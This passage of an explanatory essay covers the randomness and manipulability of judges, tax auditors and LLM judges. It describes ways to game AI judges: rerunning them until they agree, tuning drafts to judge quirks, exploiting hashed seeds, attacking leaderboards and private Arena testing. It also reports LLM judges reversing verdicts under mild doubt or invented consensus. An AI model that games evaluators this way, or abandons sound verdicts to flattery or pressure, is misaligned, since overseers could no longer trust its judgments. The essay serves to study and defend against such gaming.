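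The proof in Geary and Gouk's paper also uses an even draw between two rules, and that step holds only if gaming both at once is too expensive for at least some people. If faking a source costs only 0.4, a bad firm gains 0.1 on average by faking one and 0.2 by faking both. It therefore fakes both and always gets the loan, so the even draw never catches it. An uneven draw still helps. If the lender uses bank statements 61% of the time, faking only the statements gains slightly more than faking both. Bad firms then don't fake the reviews, and the lender catches them in the 39% of cases where it checks the reviews.

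A lender that can read both sources could also require good results in each. If faking a source costs 0.6, this deters bad firms without any randomness. If it costs 0.4, the requirement fails, because faking both costs 0.8 and guarantees the loan. So a random draw is most useful when a judge can examine only part of a submission, or when faking everything it requires is still profitable.

Geary and Gouk also show that a judge learning from past cases doesn't need far more data to learn a random rule than a fixed one, because each approaches its own best performance at the same rate as the number of cases grows. They contrast publishing the odds with keeping the rule secret, citing work by Ghalme and colleagues in which hiding a fixed rule could considerably reduce accuracy because people had to guess it.

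### Auditors who would assess different amounts

An auditor often has to decide how much a party owes, and two competent auditors may reach different figures. In *Randomness in Tax Enforcement*, Scotchmer and Slemrod (1988) asked whether a tax authority should try to remove this variation. In their model, an auditor who examines a return assesses the taxpayer's income at either m − d or m + d, with equal probability. A larger d makes the assessment more random, while the chance of an audit, the tax rate and the fine stay the same.

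They find that more randomness usually leads people to report more income. Suppose the tax rate is 30%, the authority audits 20% of returns, and an audited taxpayer owes any unpaid tax plus a fine of twice that amount. A taxpayer with logarithmic utility, a common way to model moderate dislike of risk, does best to report about $53,000 if auditors would always assess their income at $100,000. If auditors are instead equally likely to assess it at $80,000 or $120,000, the best report rises to about $62,000, and the authority's average revenue from the taxpayer rises from $24,400 to $25,500.

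The higher report is a form of insurance. A taxpayer who meets the harsh auditor ends up with the least money and so values each remaining dollar most. Reporting more income reduces the fine in that situation. The chance of a lenient auditor makes this insurance less valuable, but for most risk-averse people the fear of the harsh one matters more.

The result therefore depends on attitudes to risk. Scotchmer and Slemrod assume that people dislike risk and do not become more averse to it as they get richer. A large company that cares only about its average payment would not react to the variation, as long as its report was below both possible assessments. The effect can even reverse for fairly honest taxpayers. Some report exactly the lowest figure an auditor might assess, so when the range widens and that figure falls, they report less.

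More revenue does not mean more accurate reporting either, because, as Scotchmer and Slemrod point out, no assessment in their model is the true one, so honest reporting has no meaning. The taxpayer in the example would pay about $1,300 to avoid the added uncertainty, more than the $1,100 the authority gains from it. Scotchmer and Slemrod also construct a case in which taxpayers are better off with the added uncertainty if the authority returns the extra revenue to them.

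The case for tolerating a little randomness is stronger than the case for adding more. If auditors were perfectly consistent, a small amount of variation would do taxpayers almost no harm, so it isn't worth paying to remove. An operator could make an LLM auditor more consistent by running it many times and averaging the results, but at some point another run would cost more than the added consistency was worth. Deliberately adding variation is harder to defend. Scotchmer and Slemrod note that an authority whose auditors tossed coins would probably lose when taxpayers appealed.

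Experiments give this argument only indirect support. *Institutional Uncertainty and Taxpayer Compliance* (Alm, Jackson and McKee, 1992) found that laboratory participants complied more when they were unsure how likely an audit was, provided that their tax payments had no effect on public spending. But people may react differently to uncertainty about what an auditor will conclude than to uncertainty about whether an audit will happen. *Experimental Evidence on Taxpayer Reporting under Uncertainty* (Beck, Davis and Jung) tested uncertainty about taxable income directly and found that its effect depended on the penalty and the audit rate.

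### Standards whose exact position nobody knows

Extra caution is welcome if people would otherwise underreport their income, but a factory that cuts its pollution far below the sensible level wastes money. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, show that a vague standard can lead people to overcomply or undercomply, even if they are indifferent to risk.

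Suppose each tonne of a pollutant does 1 unit of harm. The first tonne is worth 2 to the factory that emits it, and each further tonne is worth a little less, until the tenth is worth 1. Ten tonnes is therefore best for society. If the law sets a clear limit of ten and makes violators pay for all the harm they do, the factory emits exactly ten.

Suppose the law requires "reasonable" emissions, and a court may set the limit anywhere between eight and twelve tonnes with equal probability. The court's errors are as likely to be lenient as strict, but the factory cuts its emissions to eight. At nine tonnes it would have a 25% chance of paying for all nine, and that risk costs far more than the extra tonne is worth.

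If violators pay only for the harm above the limit, the same vague standard makes the factory too careless, because going slightly over costs very little and a lenient court might not object. In this case, the factory emits about 11.4 tonnes.

Uncertainty weakens deterrence because a violator may escape liability, but it also strengthens deterrence because extra care improves the chance of escaping. The second effect is strong when liability jumps to a large amount as soon as the limit is crossed, and it disappears when liability grows from zero. A court or regulator can correct for weakened deterrence by making violators pay more. The factory has a 50% chance of being over the limit at ten tonnes, so doubling what violators pay for harm above the limit brings its emissions back to exactly ten. The same doubling would be a mistake where violators already pay for all the harm they cause. Calfee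 and Craswell add that risk aversion makes people more cautious when they are liable for all the harm.

An AI auditor that gives only a pass or a fail, with a whole contract at stake, resembles the court that charges for all the harm. If nobody can tell exactly where its threshold is, firms will overdo whatever they think it measures. This may be acceptable when the auditor checks the safety of a chemical plant, but when it checks paperwork, the result is longer documents and no more safety. An auditor that takes off a few points for each defect has the opposite problem, because firms may ignore defects that it sometimes misses.

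Whom uncertainty harms also depends on how the auditor picks its targets. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) describes a model in which more uncertainty about the law or the facts harms risk-neutral firms when larger deviations are more likely to attract enforcement. An AI auditor that scans everyone and follows up on the worst results is likewise more likely to pursue larger deviations.

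### Court verdicts that only look random

A judge's verdicts can also look random when the judge does not intend to use chance. Katz and Sandroni (2022), in *The Judging Game*, explain this by the kinds of cases that reach court. Going to court is expensive, so the two sides settle if both can see who would win. The disputes left for the judge have evenly balanced arguments, and a small shift in the judge's perception can decide them. A judge with a slight leaning will follow it almost every time, because nothing in the case outweighs it.

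A judge who knows that every case is balanced has no reason to study the arguments. Once judges stop reading, people with weak cases have a reason to go to court and hope for luck. Judges then make avoidable mistakes, so they have to start reading again. As in the inspection game, the only stable outcome is a mixture in which judges evaluate the merits some of the time and some easy cases reach court.

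In the equilibrium, judges evaluate the merits with probability 1 − 4C/S, where S is the sum in dispute and C is the cost of court to each side. For a dispute over $18,000 with costs of $900 a side, that probability is 80%. The share of easy cases in court depends on the judge's trade-off between effort and mistakes. If an avoidable mistake is 20 times as bad for the judge as the work of evaluating a case, and few judges are biased, 10% of the cases in court are easy. About 92% of an unbiased judge's verdicts are then effectively random, but only about 1% are avoidable mistakes.

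Suppose better tools make evaluating a case ten times easier. Judges do not evaluate more often, because the formula for the merits doesn't include their effort. Instead, people with easy cases settle more, and the share of easy cases in court falls to 1%. The court then does its job better, with avoidable mistakes down to 0.1%, even though its verdicts are less predictable and 99% of them are effectively random.

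In Kellogg Insight's *Is It a Coin Flip or Is It Justice?* (2025), Sandroni says that judges should not rule by flipping a coin, and that it is hard to tell a good judge from a bad one by their decisions alone. Random-looking verdicts in court are therefore weak evidence that an AI arbiter is either good or bad. A better test is to give it easy cases with known answers. Random-looking verdicts from an auditor are more worrying, because the firms it examines usually cannot settle the clear cases beforehand.

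The model leaves out some reasons for going to court. For example, a claimant who wants public vindication may refuse any settlement, however clear the case. The model also requires the two sides to keep disagreeing about the judge, even though each might learn something about what the other knows from the other's willingness to fight. In the model, a balanced case reaches court only when one side believes it knows which way the judge leans and the other side does not accept this.

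An AI arbiter that both sides could test would remove that disagreement. If a simulator showed that the model leaned slightly towards businesses, a customer with a balanced claim would expect to lose and would settle for little or nothing. This bias would affect settlements without appearing in any verdict. If the institution instead picked the arbiter at random from equal numbers of models leaning each way, both sides would expect an even chance of winning and would still settle, but for about half the sum in dispute.

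## Pre-testing: what repeated trials on the judge reveal

A random draw makes a single verdict hard to predict, but a party can often run an AI judge more than once. Pre-testing means trying a submission on the judge, or on a copy or imitation of it, before the verdict that counts. A party can abuse this by rerunning the judge on the same submission and keeping the verdict it likes, or by testing many drafts and filing the one that does best. A remedy that stops reruns completely may do much less to stop the testing of drafts.

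### Rerunning the judge until it agrees

Suppose a bad claim has a 10% chance of success each time an AI judge decides it, and that the runs are independent. If p is the chance per run, the chance of at least one success in k runs is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a judge has a 10% chance of ruling for the claimant on each independent run, the chance of at least one favorable verdict is 65% after ten runs and 90% after 22. The claimant doesn't have to change the submission or dispute an earlier verdict with the judge.

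A company could run an AI auditor repeatedly on its own computers and publish only a report that says it passed. A claimant who is free to withdraw a losing claim and file it again could do the same. Suppose half of all claims deserve to win, and the judge upholds 90% of those and 10% of the others. If each claimant runs the judge once, an outsider who hears of a favourable verdict should be 90% confident that the claim deserved it. If every claimant can run the judge 22 times and show only a favourable verdict, that confidence falls to 53%.

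An operator can make reruns less effective by basing each verdict on the majority of three runs. The bad claim then wins only if at least two of the three runs accept it, which has a probability of 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or 2.8%. The claimant needs about 81 verdicts for a 90% chance of at least one success, up from 22. With a majority of nine runs, the number rises to nearly 2,600. Majority voting helps much less in close cases. A claim with a 40% chance per run still has a 35% chance under a majority of three, and is more likely than not to succeed within two attempts.

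A binding run solves the problem more directly. The institution runs the judge once, with fresh random choices made after filing, and the result stands. The claimant may have seen two successes in 22 private trials, but the chance of success in the run that counts is still 10%. This works only if the institution controls that run and doesn't let the claimant get another run by refiling. If a company has to run the auditor itself, the auditor's software could instead publish every result, so outsiders would see the 20 failures as well as the two successes.

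### Testing drafts and filing the best

A binding run gives less protection against a party that tests many drafts, because repeated trials reveal each draft's chance of winning. Suppose the contractor from earlier sections has ten drafts of the same weak claim. Nine have a 10% chance of winning. The tenth has a 30% chance because of a quirk of the judge, but the contractor cannot tell which draft this is by reading them. The contractor tests each draft on the judge the same number of times, files the one that won most often, and then faces a single binding run.

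| Trials of each draft | Chance of filing the best draft | Chance of winning the binding run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 12% |
| 1 | 22% | 14% |
| 20 | 78% | 26% |
| 100 | over 99% | 30% |

The binding run stops the contractor from benefiting from lucky trials, so no amount of testing can raise the contractor's chance above 30%. If the best draft had a 90% chance, the contractor would have about a 90% chance.

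Verdict noise does protect against small tweaks, because a party needs many trials to tell whether a tweak helps. The share of wins in n trials has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), so precision improves only with the square root of the number of trials. If two drafts each win about half the time, a party needs roughly 200 runs of each to detect a ten-point difference between them, and about 20,000 runs of each to detect a one-point difference.

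LLM judges seem to have quirks large enough for repeated trials to find quickly. In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) had a program change the style of an answer while keeping its meaning, submit the new version to a judge, and use the score to choose the next change. Within 25 attempts, it raised the score in more than 65% of cases, by 1 to 2 points on a nine-point scale. In a test on automated reviews of research papers, one judge's average score rose from 5.3 to 7.4, but another's rose only from 7.4 to 7.7. Choosing the changes at random produced almost nine tenths of the first judge's increase, so a party can benefit from many attempts without a clever strategy. Some of the increase may be luck, because the highest of 25 noisy scores will be above average even if the text never changes. Scoring the winning answers again in a binding run would remove that part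 of the increase.

Researchers can exploit a judge's errors unintentionally. To measure how easily a chatbot produces harmful content, some generate up to 10,000 responses to variations of a request and have an LLM judge pick out the most harmful. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand, it will flag about ten in 10,000 harmless responses, and the chatbot will appear to have failed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with human labels on 6,642 responses and found that false alarms disproportionately inflate this method's apparent success. It recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request and lowering the reported success rate to account for wrong flags.

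### Why complexity offers no protection

An AI judge's verdict is a function f(x, s) of the submission x and the random seed s. A party can rerun the judge on the same x to look for a seed that wins, or test different drafts to find the x that wins with the largest share of seeds.

A deterministic judge makes no random choices, so its verdict is f(x). However complex the model is, anyone who has the program can predict the verdict on any draft by running it once, provided the final judgment uses the same version and settings. The contractor therefore needs only ten runs to identify the best of ten drafts, compared with about 1,000 to identify it almost for certain with a noisy judge.

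Even if an institution keeps its model private, a party may be able to imitate it by training a model on past submissions and verdicts, or by using a public model that scores drafts similarly. Suppose the judge's scores for different drafts have a standard deviation of one point, and the imitation's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with the judge's. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, picking the best of ten drafts with the real judge gains 1.54 points on average, while picking with the imitation gains 60% of that, or 0.92. But the party can query its imitation as often as it likes, and with about 120 drafts it would gain the full 1.54 points. In practice, the gain may be smaller, since extreme scores may come from quirks of the imitation that the judge doesn't share.

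Yang and colleagues measured how well such substitutes work. Answers tuned to one judge often lost their advantage when another judge evaluated them. All five judges preferred longer answers, however, so a party could learn to write at length from even a crude imitation. Answers tuned to Alibaba's Qwen3 carried over unusually well. Yang and colleagues suggest that other models may have picked up Qwen3's preferences by training on its output. If so, an imitation trained on the judge's own written verdicts could be a better substitute than an unrelated model of the same quality.

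### Surprise questions in interactive proofs

In the 1980s, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, a precise model of a checker facing someone who wants to fool it. A prover tries to convince the checker of a claim by answering random questions.

Suppose the prover claims to know a secret number s whose square is a public number v. All the arithmetic keeps just the remainder after division by a large number n, which makes square roots extremely hard to find without knowing n's factors. The prover picks a random number r and sends its square, x = r². The checker then tosses a coin and asks for either r or r × s. An honest prover can supply either one. The checker squares the answer, which should give x in the first case and x × v in the second.

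A cheat who doesn't know s can prepare for one question but not both, because if he had both answers for the same x, he could divide one by the other to get s. If he expects the checker to ask for r, he follows the normal procedure. If he expects the other question, he picks a random y and sends x = y²/v, so that y will pass the test. He therefore has a 1/2 chance of passing each round and about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20. If he could foresee the coin tosses, he would pass every time, so the proof convinces the checker only because the prover must commit to x before learning each question.

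In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir showed how to replace the live checker with a hash function, a fixed public function whose output looks random. The prover feeds in the values of x for all the rounds and uses the output as the questions. Anyone can then check the finished proof. But the prover sees the questions before anyone else sees the proof, and if they don't suit him, he can pick new values and try again. With 20 rounds, a cheat needs about a million attempts, which a computer can make in seconds, and nobody sees the failures. Cryptographers prevent this by using at least 128 rounds, or the equivalent, so that the expected number of attempts is more than any computer could make.

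An arbitral institution could make the same mistake with an AI judge. Suppose it computes the seed by hashing the submission, so that anyone can reproduce the verdict. A claimant who can run the judge adds a space to the end of the claim, computes the new verdict and repeats this until the claim wins. For the bad claim with a 10% chance, 22 versions give a 90% chance of finding a winner, even if the institution allows only one filing and one run. The cryptographers' solution of adding rounds works less well here, because each extra round of the proof halves a cheat's chances, whereas extra runs of an LLM judge cannot correct a mistake it makes in most runs. The institution should instead use a seed that the claimant cannot know or influence when filing, such as one the institution draws or unseals afterwards.

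### How a hidden test set wears out

An auditor might test a company's AI system on 1,000 secret questions and report the score each time the company submits a new version. The first score is a fair estimate of the system's performance on similar questions. Later scores are less reliable, because the company can use each one to learn about the 1,000 questions. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis, since each new test depends on earlier results.

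Machine-learning competitions have the same problem. Participants submit answers to a fixed set of questions, and a public leaderboard shows how many they got right. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. For yes-or-no questions, the attacker submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. With 1,000 questions, a random set typically differs from 50% by only one or two points, but the majority vote adds up these small advantages. In a simulation in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015), a version of this attack raised the score from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions, though the attacker would still get only half of any new questions right.

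Blum and Hardt prove that on an ordinary leaderboard with n questions, k submissions can create an error of the order of √(k/n). Their alternative, the Ladder, shows a new score, rounded, only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of two percentage points, a participant's score can improve only about 50 times, so most submissions reveal very little. The Ladder's error is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), and no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log k/n). With 4,000 questions, going from 10 submissions to 1,000 raises the error bound tenfold for the ordinary leaderboard but by only about 13% for the Ladder.

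Honest participants lose little under the Ladder. When Blum and Hardt used it to recalculate the results of a real competition with 1,785 valid submissions, the ranking barely changed. Under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no efficient method can accurately answer many more than n² questions about a dataset of n points if each question can depend on earlier answers. Blum and Hardt explain that this limit doesn't apply to the Ladder because it doesn't answer every question.

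Another remedy is to add noise to the answers. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), by Cynthia Dwork and co-authors, proposes a reusable holdout, a set of test data that analysts may consult repeatedly but never see. The analyst first measures a result on freely available data. If the hidden data roughly agree, the system confirms the analyst's figure. If they don't, it returns the figure from the hidden data with random noise added. It also adds noise to the comparison, so the analyst cannot learn exactly how large a difference counts as disagreement.

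The guarantee rests on differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect the answers. Suppose replacing one of the n hidden examples can change the probability of any set of answers by a factor of at most e^τ. Then, for any measurement the analyst chooses based on those answers, the chance that its result on the hidden data is off by τ or more is at most 6e^(−τ²n). With τ at 0.05, this bound is less than 3 in 10,000 for 4,000 examples but almost 50% for 1,000, so the guarantee is useful only for large test sets. The system also has to stop after a limited number of disagreements, because each one uses up some of the protection.

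Noise works here because the system limits the total information it gives out. An LLM judge that merely varies from run to run has no such limit, so a party can average the judge's verdicts over as many runs as it can get.

### The AAA's Resolution Simulator

Some institutions help parties pre-test their judge. The AAA's Resolution Simulator, which the contractor used at the start, lets one party upload the arguments and evidence for both sides and correct the system's summaries. It then analyzes each issue, with references to the documents, and produces a simulated decision that no human arbitrator reviews. The American Arbitration Association's product page, *Resolution Simulator*, lists "testing strategies" among the uses, calls the process repeatable and mentions no limit on the number of simulations. Each trial also reveals much more than a win or loss, because the analysis of each issue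 shows the contractor which part of the draft to change.

The AAA argues that the tool helps parties understand their position and so make better decisions before a dispute escalates. Ambrogi (2026), in *American Arbitration Association Launches Resolution Simulator, Expanding Its AI Arbitrator Tool*, reports that parties can use it to refine their strategy, set realistic expectations with clients, and decide whether to settle or try mediation.

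The argument that forecasts help parties settle is a good one. Suppose the contractor thinks the $18,000 claim has a 70% chance of succeeding, the customer puts it at 40%, and arbitration would cost each side $900. The contractor will accept no less than $11,700 and the customer will pay no more than $8,100, so they cannot agree. If both then see a forecast of 55%, the contractor will accept anything above $9,000 and the customer will pay up to $10,800. They can settle between those amounts without paying for a hearing or an award.

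However, each party runs the simulator alone and has to write the opponent's case. A contractor who writes a weak defence for the customer will get an overly optimistic forecast and may refuse a reasonable offer. A more careful contractor can write several strong defences and look for the draft of its own claim that wins against most of them, whether through better evidence or just better wording.

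An institution could make redrafting harder, and keep most of the benefit for settlement, by waiting until both sides had filed. It could then run the simulation on the complete record and show both of them the forecast. If the analysis revealed a missing document, the institution could let the parties add evidence but not rewrite their arguments, so the contractor could still submit the email in which the customer approved the work. But both sides would already have paid to prepare their cases, and the AAA's tool is meant to help them before that.

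### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Developers of AI models have pre-tested a judge on a large scale at Chatbot Arena, a public ranking now known as Arena. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model then turns the votes into scores. The judge is a crowd of people rather than an AI system, but repeated trials have the same effects.

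In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed records of about two million of these contests. They found that the platform had let some developers test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the score they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google between January and March. They found none from academic laboratories. The researchers disclose that many of them work at Cohere, which competes in the ranking.

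To see how much a developer could gain by luck alone, *The Leaderboard Illusion* entered two identical copies of a Cohere model on LMArena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was within the expected noise. This is correct, but a developer that can discard low scores benefits from that noise. The intervals of about ±20 points imply a standard error of about 10, so the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would score roughly 20 points too high on average. A new score based only on votes cast after release would remove this advantage, as a binding run does.

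Such a score would not remove the benefit of choosing between versions that really differ. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. According to The Decoder, LMArena called it "a positive thing" if testing helps developers fit their models to the preferences of millions of people. That is a fair defence if the ranking is meant to measure what voters like, but if people read it as a measure of general ability, fitting a model to voters' preferences is a way of gaming it.

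The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered in LMArena's ranking differed from the publicly available one. LMArena said the entered version was "customized" to "optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It said Meta should have made this clearer, and added the public version to the ranking separately.

Private testing also gives developers data they can use to imitate the judge. Singh and colleagues found that entering three versions instead of one raised the entrant's share of the platform's prompts from 5.9% to 19.4%. They then trained a model on different mixtures of data. Increasing the share of Arena data from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on a test that resembles the Arena from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

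Singh and colleagues recommend that the platform permanently publish every version's score and limit each developer to, say, three private versions at a time. Readers could then see how many attempts lay behind a high score. Arena has since tightened some of its rules. Its April 2026 policy requires developers to confirm in writing that a model they test before release is identical to the one they intend to release, and to make it available within two weeks of the score. These rules stop a developer from testing one model and releasing another, but a developer could still comply with both by testing ten versions and releasing the best one.

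### Limits on trials and who can get around them

An institution that wants to allow some pre-testing can limit the number of trials, charge for them, delay the results or reveal less in each trial. A party with more accounts, money or time can get around each of these restrictions more easily than others can.

A cap on trials works only if the institution knows who is asking. A company can spread its trials over subsidiaries or employees, and a law firm can combine what it learns from hundreds of clients without breaking any rule. In Zheng's work on the Ladder, the bound on the error becomes (M log k/n)^(1/3) if a participant has M accounts, so eight times as many accounts double it, while extra submissions from the same accounts hardly change it. A participant who opens a new account for every submission gets as much information as from an ordinary leaderboard.

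Fees make the second kind of abuse less profitable. For the contractor with ten drafts, testing each draft 100 times adds 18 percentage points to the chance of winning $18,000, a gain worth $3,240. Testing each draft 20 times is worth about $2,440, and testing each once about $440. A fee of $50 per trial would make all three plans unprofitable, while a party that wanted a single forecast could easily afford it. But for a claim of $1.8 million, the same plans are worth 100 times as much, so the fee would have to be about $5,000. A fee therefore needs to rise with the sum at stake. Even then, a company with a thousand similar disputes can pay to find a good template once and use it in all of them.

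Delay works best against a party that needs many rounds of learning. Blum and Hardt cite an earlier method by Dwork and co-authors whose error is on the order of √(r log(k)/n), where r is the number of rounds in which new questions depend on earlier answers. If results arrive once a month, a party with three months gets three rounds, however many drafts it submits. But the party can compare ten finished drafts in one round. A company that expects disputes for years also has time to wait for results, unlike a claimant with a filing deadline.

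Revealing less in each trial slows learning, but a judge can easily reveal more than intended. Zheng describes a leaderboard that hides the scores and shows only exact ranks. A participant with two accounts submits two sets of answers that differ on one question, and the ranks show which set is better. The participant repeats this for each question and eventually finds every correct answer. Zheng also found an attack on the version of the Ladder that sets its margin automatically, which Blum and Hardt had recommended for practical use. Zheng concludes that a leaderboard must sometimes show participants with different scores as tied.

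Noise can undo the benefit of coarse feedback. Suppose a judge reports only whether a draft wins or loses. If the judge is deterministic, two weak drafts lose every time, and the contractor cannot tell which is closer to winning. If the judge is noisy, one draft might win 10 trials out of 100 and the other 30, so repeated trials give the contractor a fairly precise score for each. An institution can prevent some of this by storing its first answer and repeating it whenever somebody submits the same text. A party could still get new answers by making trivial changes, so the institution would also have to treat near-identical drafts as the same.

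Coarse feedback also hurts honest users. A contractor who learns only that the claim would probably lose may never discover that the reason is a missing email. An institution could tell parties which kinds of evidence are missing and withhold the score, because evidence is much harder to improve by rewriting.

These limits don't affect a party that has its own copy of the judge. If an institution uses a model that anyone can download, and its instructions to the model leak, a party can run thousands of trials on its own computers without paying a fee or leaving a record. The party still cannot know the seed for a binding run, but it can work out how each draft would do on average.

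## How unstable and how persuadable LLM judges are

How much a party gains from trying a judge repeatedly depends on how often the verdict changes when the submission stays the same, and on how much the party's words can influence the verdict. Researchers have measured both, mostly on models that have since been replaced.

### Asking the same question again

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested two small, older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, on pairs of answers to 29 questions. Each model judged each pair 50 times at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts on a pair went against its majority verdict for that pair. For a pair with exactly this rate and no ties, two runs of the judge would give different verdicts 23.5% of the time (2 × 0.136 × 0.864 = 0.235).

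Most of the noise came from 15 of the 29 questions, where an average of 23.6% of verdicts went against the majority, compared with 2.9% on the other 14. The unstable questions were mainly about coding, writing and reasoning. Yagubyan deliberately paired answers of similar quality, which should produce the most noise. The judges had to name a winner even when their own scores barely separated the two answers. When they scored each answer separately out of 10, the answers in a pair differed by an average of only 0.19 points with GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 with GPT-4.1-mini, while repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6.

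A single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and a vote of 11 runs matched it 95% of the time. But on the 15 unstable questions, even a vote of 15 runs matched it only 90% of the time. An arbiter always has to name a winner, but it could publish the vote count with its ruling to show how close the case was.

Setting the temperature to zero reduced the share of stray verdicts to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remainder to rounding and to the way OpenAI's servers group requests. But the experiment shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so some of the changes at either temperature may come from sensitivity to order. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) sent GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini exactly the same prompt again at temperature zero, and only 2 of 200 verdicts changed.

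Newer models are fairly steady too. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine models from four companies, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers repeated each question ten times, added strings of random characters to the instructions, and swapped the order of two opposing arguments. Averaged over the three tests, 2% to 9% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. They chose borderline items, so the rates for ordinary cases are probably lower.

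A more consistent LLM judge isn't necessarily more accurate. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that switching off sampling, so that a model always gave the same rating, lowered its agreement with human judges. An operator that wants less noise may therefore do better to average several runs than to switch off sampling.

### When only the wording changes

Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning and tried both versions on ten questions with each model. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 comparisons. Each majority came from only 20 trials, so noise probably explains some of these changes.

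Legal scholars have found the same problem in questions of interpretation. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) describes a test by Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman that used five legal scenarios with 20 paraphrases of each. It also reports that Jonathan Choi extended the test in 2025 to 2,000 paraphrases of each. Choi found that the models' answers were unreliable, in ways that differed from model to model. According to Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges*, a researcher named Chen sent ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude more than 800,000 queries about 100 historical questions of interpretation, and concluded that their answers were arbitrary and inconsistent over time.

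Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein show in *Generative Misinterpretation* that a small change in model version or phrasing can reverse an LLM's reading of a contract. In one example, a prenuptial agreement counted a marriage as lasting until either spouse filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew, and filed again years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. Arbel and Hoffman had found that an OpenAI model considered "second" more than 100 times as probable as "first" as the next word of its answer. In a later version of the same model, "first" was more than twice as probable as "second". The wording of the answer also mattered. GPT-3.5 favoured the first filing when the choice was between "the first filing" and "the second filing", but favoured the second when it was between "the date of the first filing" and "the date of the second filing". On a multiple-choice version,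 it almost always picked option A, whatever that option said.

A model's own earlier words can also change its answer. Kevin Newsom, a US appeals judge, asked ChatGPT to define "landscaping" and then asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted. ChatGPT said yes. Grimmelmann and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same two questions, and it said no. When its definition happened to end a list of examples with "other features", GPT-3.5 was three times as likely to say yes as no.

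These experiments used models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3, so they show how an LLM judge can fail but not how often current ones do. Some of the sensitivity may come from how researchers measure it. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, found that models' results varied much less between phrasings when an LLM judge marked their answers, and concluded that modern models are more robust than people had thought. This criticism applies most to the prenuptial example, which relies on the probability of a single word, and less to Yagubyan's test, which counted final verdicts.

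An operator can test its own judge with the benchmark in *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), which checks whether verdicts stay the same when the instructions are rephrased.

### Pressure after the verdict

Some AI judges let people dispute a verdict, as when a user appeals against an automated moderation decision. *Jagged Judges* asked models to decide, for example, whether a text was toxic, unsafe or written by AI. It recorded each model's first verdict and then applied six levels of pressure for up to ten turns of conversation. The table shows how many of the models' yes-or-no verdicts differed from the original.

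| Level | What the judge faces | Changed after one turn | Changed after ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mild doubt | 14% | 27% |
| 2 | A counterargument | 19% | 24% |
| 3 | An appeal to expert authority | 22% | 26% |
| 4 | A made-up consensus of reviewers | 32% | 44% |
| 5 | Levels 1 to 4 in random order | 22% | 37% |
| 6 | Another AI model that adapts its arguments | 31% | 55% |

Text with no bearing on the merits can therefore get a judge to reverse its verdict. Expressing mild doubt, which gives the judge no reason to change its mind, changed about a quarter of verdicts, and claiming a false consensus changed more than two fifths. Repeating a mild challenge had little further effect after the second turn, but the AI persuader's success kept rising through all ten turns.

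When the judges used a five-point scale, and only a move of about two points counted as a change, mild doubt changed 0.5% of verdicts in the first turn. But the scale offered little protection against a determined persuader, who had changed 45% of verdicts by the tenth turn.

*Jagged Judges* gives headline ranges of 25–71% for fixed challenges and 62–91% for the AI persuader. These match the spread between tasks, averaged over the nine models, rather than the spread between models. The fixed-challenge range corresponds to the made-up consensus on yes-or-no tasks. The persuader's range is well above its tenth-turn rates, so it is safer to treat it as an upper estimate. Choosing borderline items also raised the rates for the first five levels. On an unselected sample from one safety task, the rates for those levels were 5 to 13 percentage points lower, but the persuader still changed about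 70% of verdicts.

How consistent a model was when a question was repeated did not predict whether it would keep its verdicts under pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent of the nine models when the researchers only repeated or rearranged the question, changing 2% of its verdicts, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure. A single scripted challenge changed 32% of GPT-5's verdicts and 7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

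### Abandoning a verdict without following the challenger

Dutta and Moharir took 100 pairs of answers from two public benchmarks, recorded which answer GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini preferred, and then challenged each choice. A neutral request to reconsider changed none of the 200 verdicts. Challenges in favour of the rejected answer changed 49%, and those that claimed experts disagreed changed 74%. The models had reported confidence of at least 70 out of 100 in every verdict, so an operator could not have used low confidence to identify the verdicts likely to change.

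Every challenge in this test named the answer the model had rejected, so the model could have reversed its verdict either because it adopts whatever answer a challenge names or because it gives way whenever somebody objects. To distinguish the two, Dutta and Moharir ran a second test in which they chose the named answer without regard to the model's verdict, so about half of the challenges supported what the model had already said.

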